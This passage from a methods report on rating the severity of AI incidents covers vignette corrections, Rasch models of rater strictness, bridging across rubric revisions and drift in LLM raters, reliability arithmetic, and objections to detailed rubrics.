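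The correction assumes response consistency, meaning that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured, and vignette equivalence, meaning that everybody understands each vignette in the same way. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) devised tests of both assumptions and applied them to a sample of older people in England who rated their own physical and mental functioning. The tests rejected both assumptions, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency.

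Response consistency may be easier to meet for AI incidents, because raters judge other people's misfortunes in both the vignettes and the incidents. Vignette equivalence would fail if some raters counted a near miss as harm and others didn't, so vignettes can't repair an ambiguous rubric. They also add work, though *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing the most informative ones and reducing survey costs.

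#### Models of each rater's strictness

Exam boards often correct for strict markers with a statistical model that John Linacre introduced in 1989, the many-facet Rasch model. Adapted to incidents, a basic version is

$$\log \frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \lambda_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_{ijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives incident $i$ level $k$, $\theta_i$ is the incident's severity, $\lambda_j$ is how reluctant the rater is to use high levels, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move from level $k-1$ to level $k$. The model estimates all of these together from the ratings.

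Suppose a rater with $\lambda = 0$ is equally likely to give an incident a 2 or a 3. For a rater with $\lambda = 1$, the odds of a 3 against a 2 fall to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so that rater would choose the 3 only 27% of the time. An analyst who knows both values of $\lambda$ can compare the two raters' incidents fairly. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, a simulation study of clinical exams held at several centres, uses this type of model to adjust each student's score.

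The value of the correction depends on how much raters differ in general strictness. *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model* studied 55 people who rated candidates for chief resident at a hospital. Their strictness ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 on a log-odds scale. For the same candidate and question, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about 84 times the strictest rater's. Among the neonatal reviewers, strictness explained only 3% of the variation. An organisation should measure how much of the variation in its own ratings comes from strictness before it adopts a correction.

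The model can't separate a rater's harshness from the severity of the incidents unless raters score some of the same incidents. If rater A scores only this year's incidents and rater B only last year's, higher scores this year could mean that A is harsher or that the incidents were worse. Anchor incidents and double ratings give raters these shared incidents.

The standard model also assumes that each rater's strictness stays constant, which a trend analyst has to question. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets strictness change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists other assumptions that may not hold, such as that all raters are equally consistent. More flexible models need more ratings, and a database with two raters and a few hundred incidents may not have enough.

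### Overlap the old and new versions

Rubrics have to change, but ratings from the old and new versions can't form a single trend unless someone measures how much the revision shifted them. The AI Incident Tracker release notes for MIT's June 2025 revision, for example, give no comparison of the old and new ratings. Overlap coding would provide one by having the same raters grade the same sample under both versions, with a gap in between. Half the raters would start with the old version and half with the new.

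Suppose raters grade the same 200 incidents under the old and new rubrics. They rate 30 as severe under the old rubric and 42 under the new one, with 26 rated severe under both. The change of rubric has raised the severe share from 15% to 21%, an increase of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). An analyst can mark the change on the chart and subtract the 6 points from later years when comparing them with earlier ones. This is an average difference, so it can't be used to convert individual ratings from one rubric to the other.

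Automated rating needs the same treatment. The organisation should fix the exact model version, instructions and settings, change them only on an announced date, and store every output. Before a company withdraws the old model, both the old and new models should rate the whole database. This is inexpensive with software and would show the break in the ratings for each year separately. An organisation that keeps its own copy of a model with published weights can postpone switching, although that model may be weaker than the newest commercial ones.

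*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to analyse more than 100,000 essay scores given by language models. In four of five comparisons between versions, a change in the language model's strictness came with a change in its agreement with human markers. A database that regularly compared its model with human raters would therefore probably have detected most such shifts, though not all.

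Anchors can also show whether a new model uses the whole scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of how models grade summaries, fits separate Rasch models to ratings from people and from language models and checks that both groups use all five score levels. A tracker could publish the same check each year.

### How many raters and incidents?

Averaging several independent ratings makes the result more reliable. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ ratings:

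$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The table starts from 0.31, the agreement between MIT's two experts, treated as if it were an ICC. The next column uses a hypothetical 0.50, and the last uses the 0.63 that reviewers reached with the neonatal scale.

| Ratings averaged | One rating at 0.31 | One rating at 0.50 | One rating at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
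| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes nine raters if each has a reliability of 0.31, four at 0.50 and three at 0.63. Improving the rubric is a one-off cost, while extra raters cost money for every incident, so it makes sense to improve the rubric first. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent, so adding raters who share a misunderstanding of the rubric will help less.

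Rating many incidents once is often a more efficient way to measure a trend than rating a few incidents six times. Random errors largely cancel in a yearly average, but adding raters doesn't remove a shift in strictness that they all share. An organisation with a limited budget should spend it on anchors and on rechecking incidents near the top of the scale.

Having a second rater check only the incidents flagged as severe can take little work. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, raters flagged 45 as severe, 16 correctly and 29 wrongly. If a second rater with the same skill and independent errors had to confirm each flag, about 13 correct flags and one wrong flag would remain. Real raters would make some of the same mistakes on borderline cases, so the gain would be smaller. The organisation must also apply the check to every year, because introducing it halfway through a series could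 cut the count of severe incidents by two thirds.

The remaining question is how many incidents are needed to measure agreement between raters. Before their study, Lewis and colleagues calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would be with 60 cases and four raters per case.

| True ICC | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |

Salaets and colleagues planned to have two observers rate each of 120 events, and expected an interval narrower than 0.25 if the ICC was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both plans require 240 ratings, which is a reasonable minimum for publishing a database's reliability figure. MIT's pilot included only 20 reviews.

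Showing that a new rubric is more reliable takes more incidents. Suppose the old rubric has a true ICC of 0.31 and the new one 0.50, and each is tested on a separate set of 60 incidents with four raters. By the figures above, the difference of 0.19 would be about as large as its margin of error, so the study would miss the improvement roughly half the time. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 120 incidents per rubric. Using the same incidents for both rubrics would make the comparison more precise.

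### Objections to a detailed rubric

#### It is slow

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, or about 600 a year. If a rater needs 20 minutes per incident to read the reports and complete the form, double rating would take 400 hours a year, or about ten weeks of full-time work. Anchors and overlap coding would take more time. Dixon and Frase argue that simple, adaptable categories encourage people to report incidents, and a long form could discourage the volunteers on whom some databases depend.

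A language model could complete the forms for all incidents while people double-rate a random sample of at least 60 incidents and every incident the model rates as severe. That would take perhaps a quarter of the time. An organisation that rates incidents only for triage needs just a rough order, so it can skip most of this procedure.

#### It can miss new kinds of harm

Detailed criteria describe the harms their writers had already seen. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". But continually revising the categories to keep up with new technology makes old and new figures impossible to compare.

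Hoffmann and Frase's framework for CSET lets users add types of harm. A severity rubric should do the same, with a general table for harms that fit no listed type and a written description of each such harm. The neonatal study suggests that raters will agree poorly on the general table, so those ratings should stay out of the headline trend. If more than an agreed share of incidents, such as 5%, falls under the general table, the organisation should define a new type of harm and rate a sample of older incidents for it.

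No rubric for single incidents will capture harms, such as lost jobs, that build up across many events, so those harms need the separate monitoring of rates that Gomez and colleagues propose.

#### Raters can agree on the wrong thing

The most serious objection to precise criteria is that they may measure what is easy to observe instead of what matters. King and colleagues note that very concrete questions about large concepts often produce answers that are more reliable but not more valid.

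A rubric for psychological harm could give a 1 if a victim reports distress, a 2 if they miss work or see a therapist, and a 3 if they are admitted to a hospital. Raters who know these facts would seldom disagree. But someone who can't afford a therapist and keeps working would get a lower rating than someone equally distressed who sees one. If therapy became cheaper, more victims would see therapists, and ratings would rise over the years even if nobody suffered more.

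Gomez and colleagues warn that threshold-based systems favour harms that are easy to quantify, such as deaths and property damage, over diffuse harms and those that fall mainly on marginalised groups. They propose adjusting severity for vulnerable victims. An adjustment gives raters one more thing to disagree about, so for trends it would be safer to record vulnerability as a fact, for example that the victim was a child, and to publish separate figures.

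There is no gold standard for checking severity ratings, but some incidents eventually lead to a court judgment, an inquest or an official inquiry. A database could compare its six-month ratings with what these later established about the victims. Most incidents never receive this scrutiny, so the comparison would cover an unrepresentative group. Even so, if incidents rated minor often turned out to have caused severe harm, the criteria would need rewriting, however well the raters had agreed.
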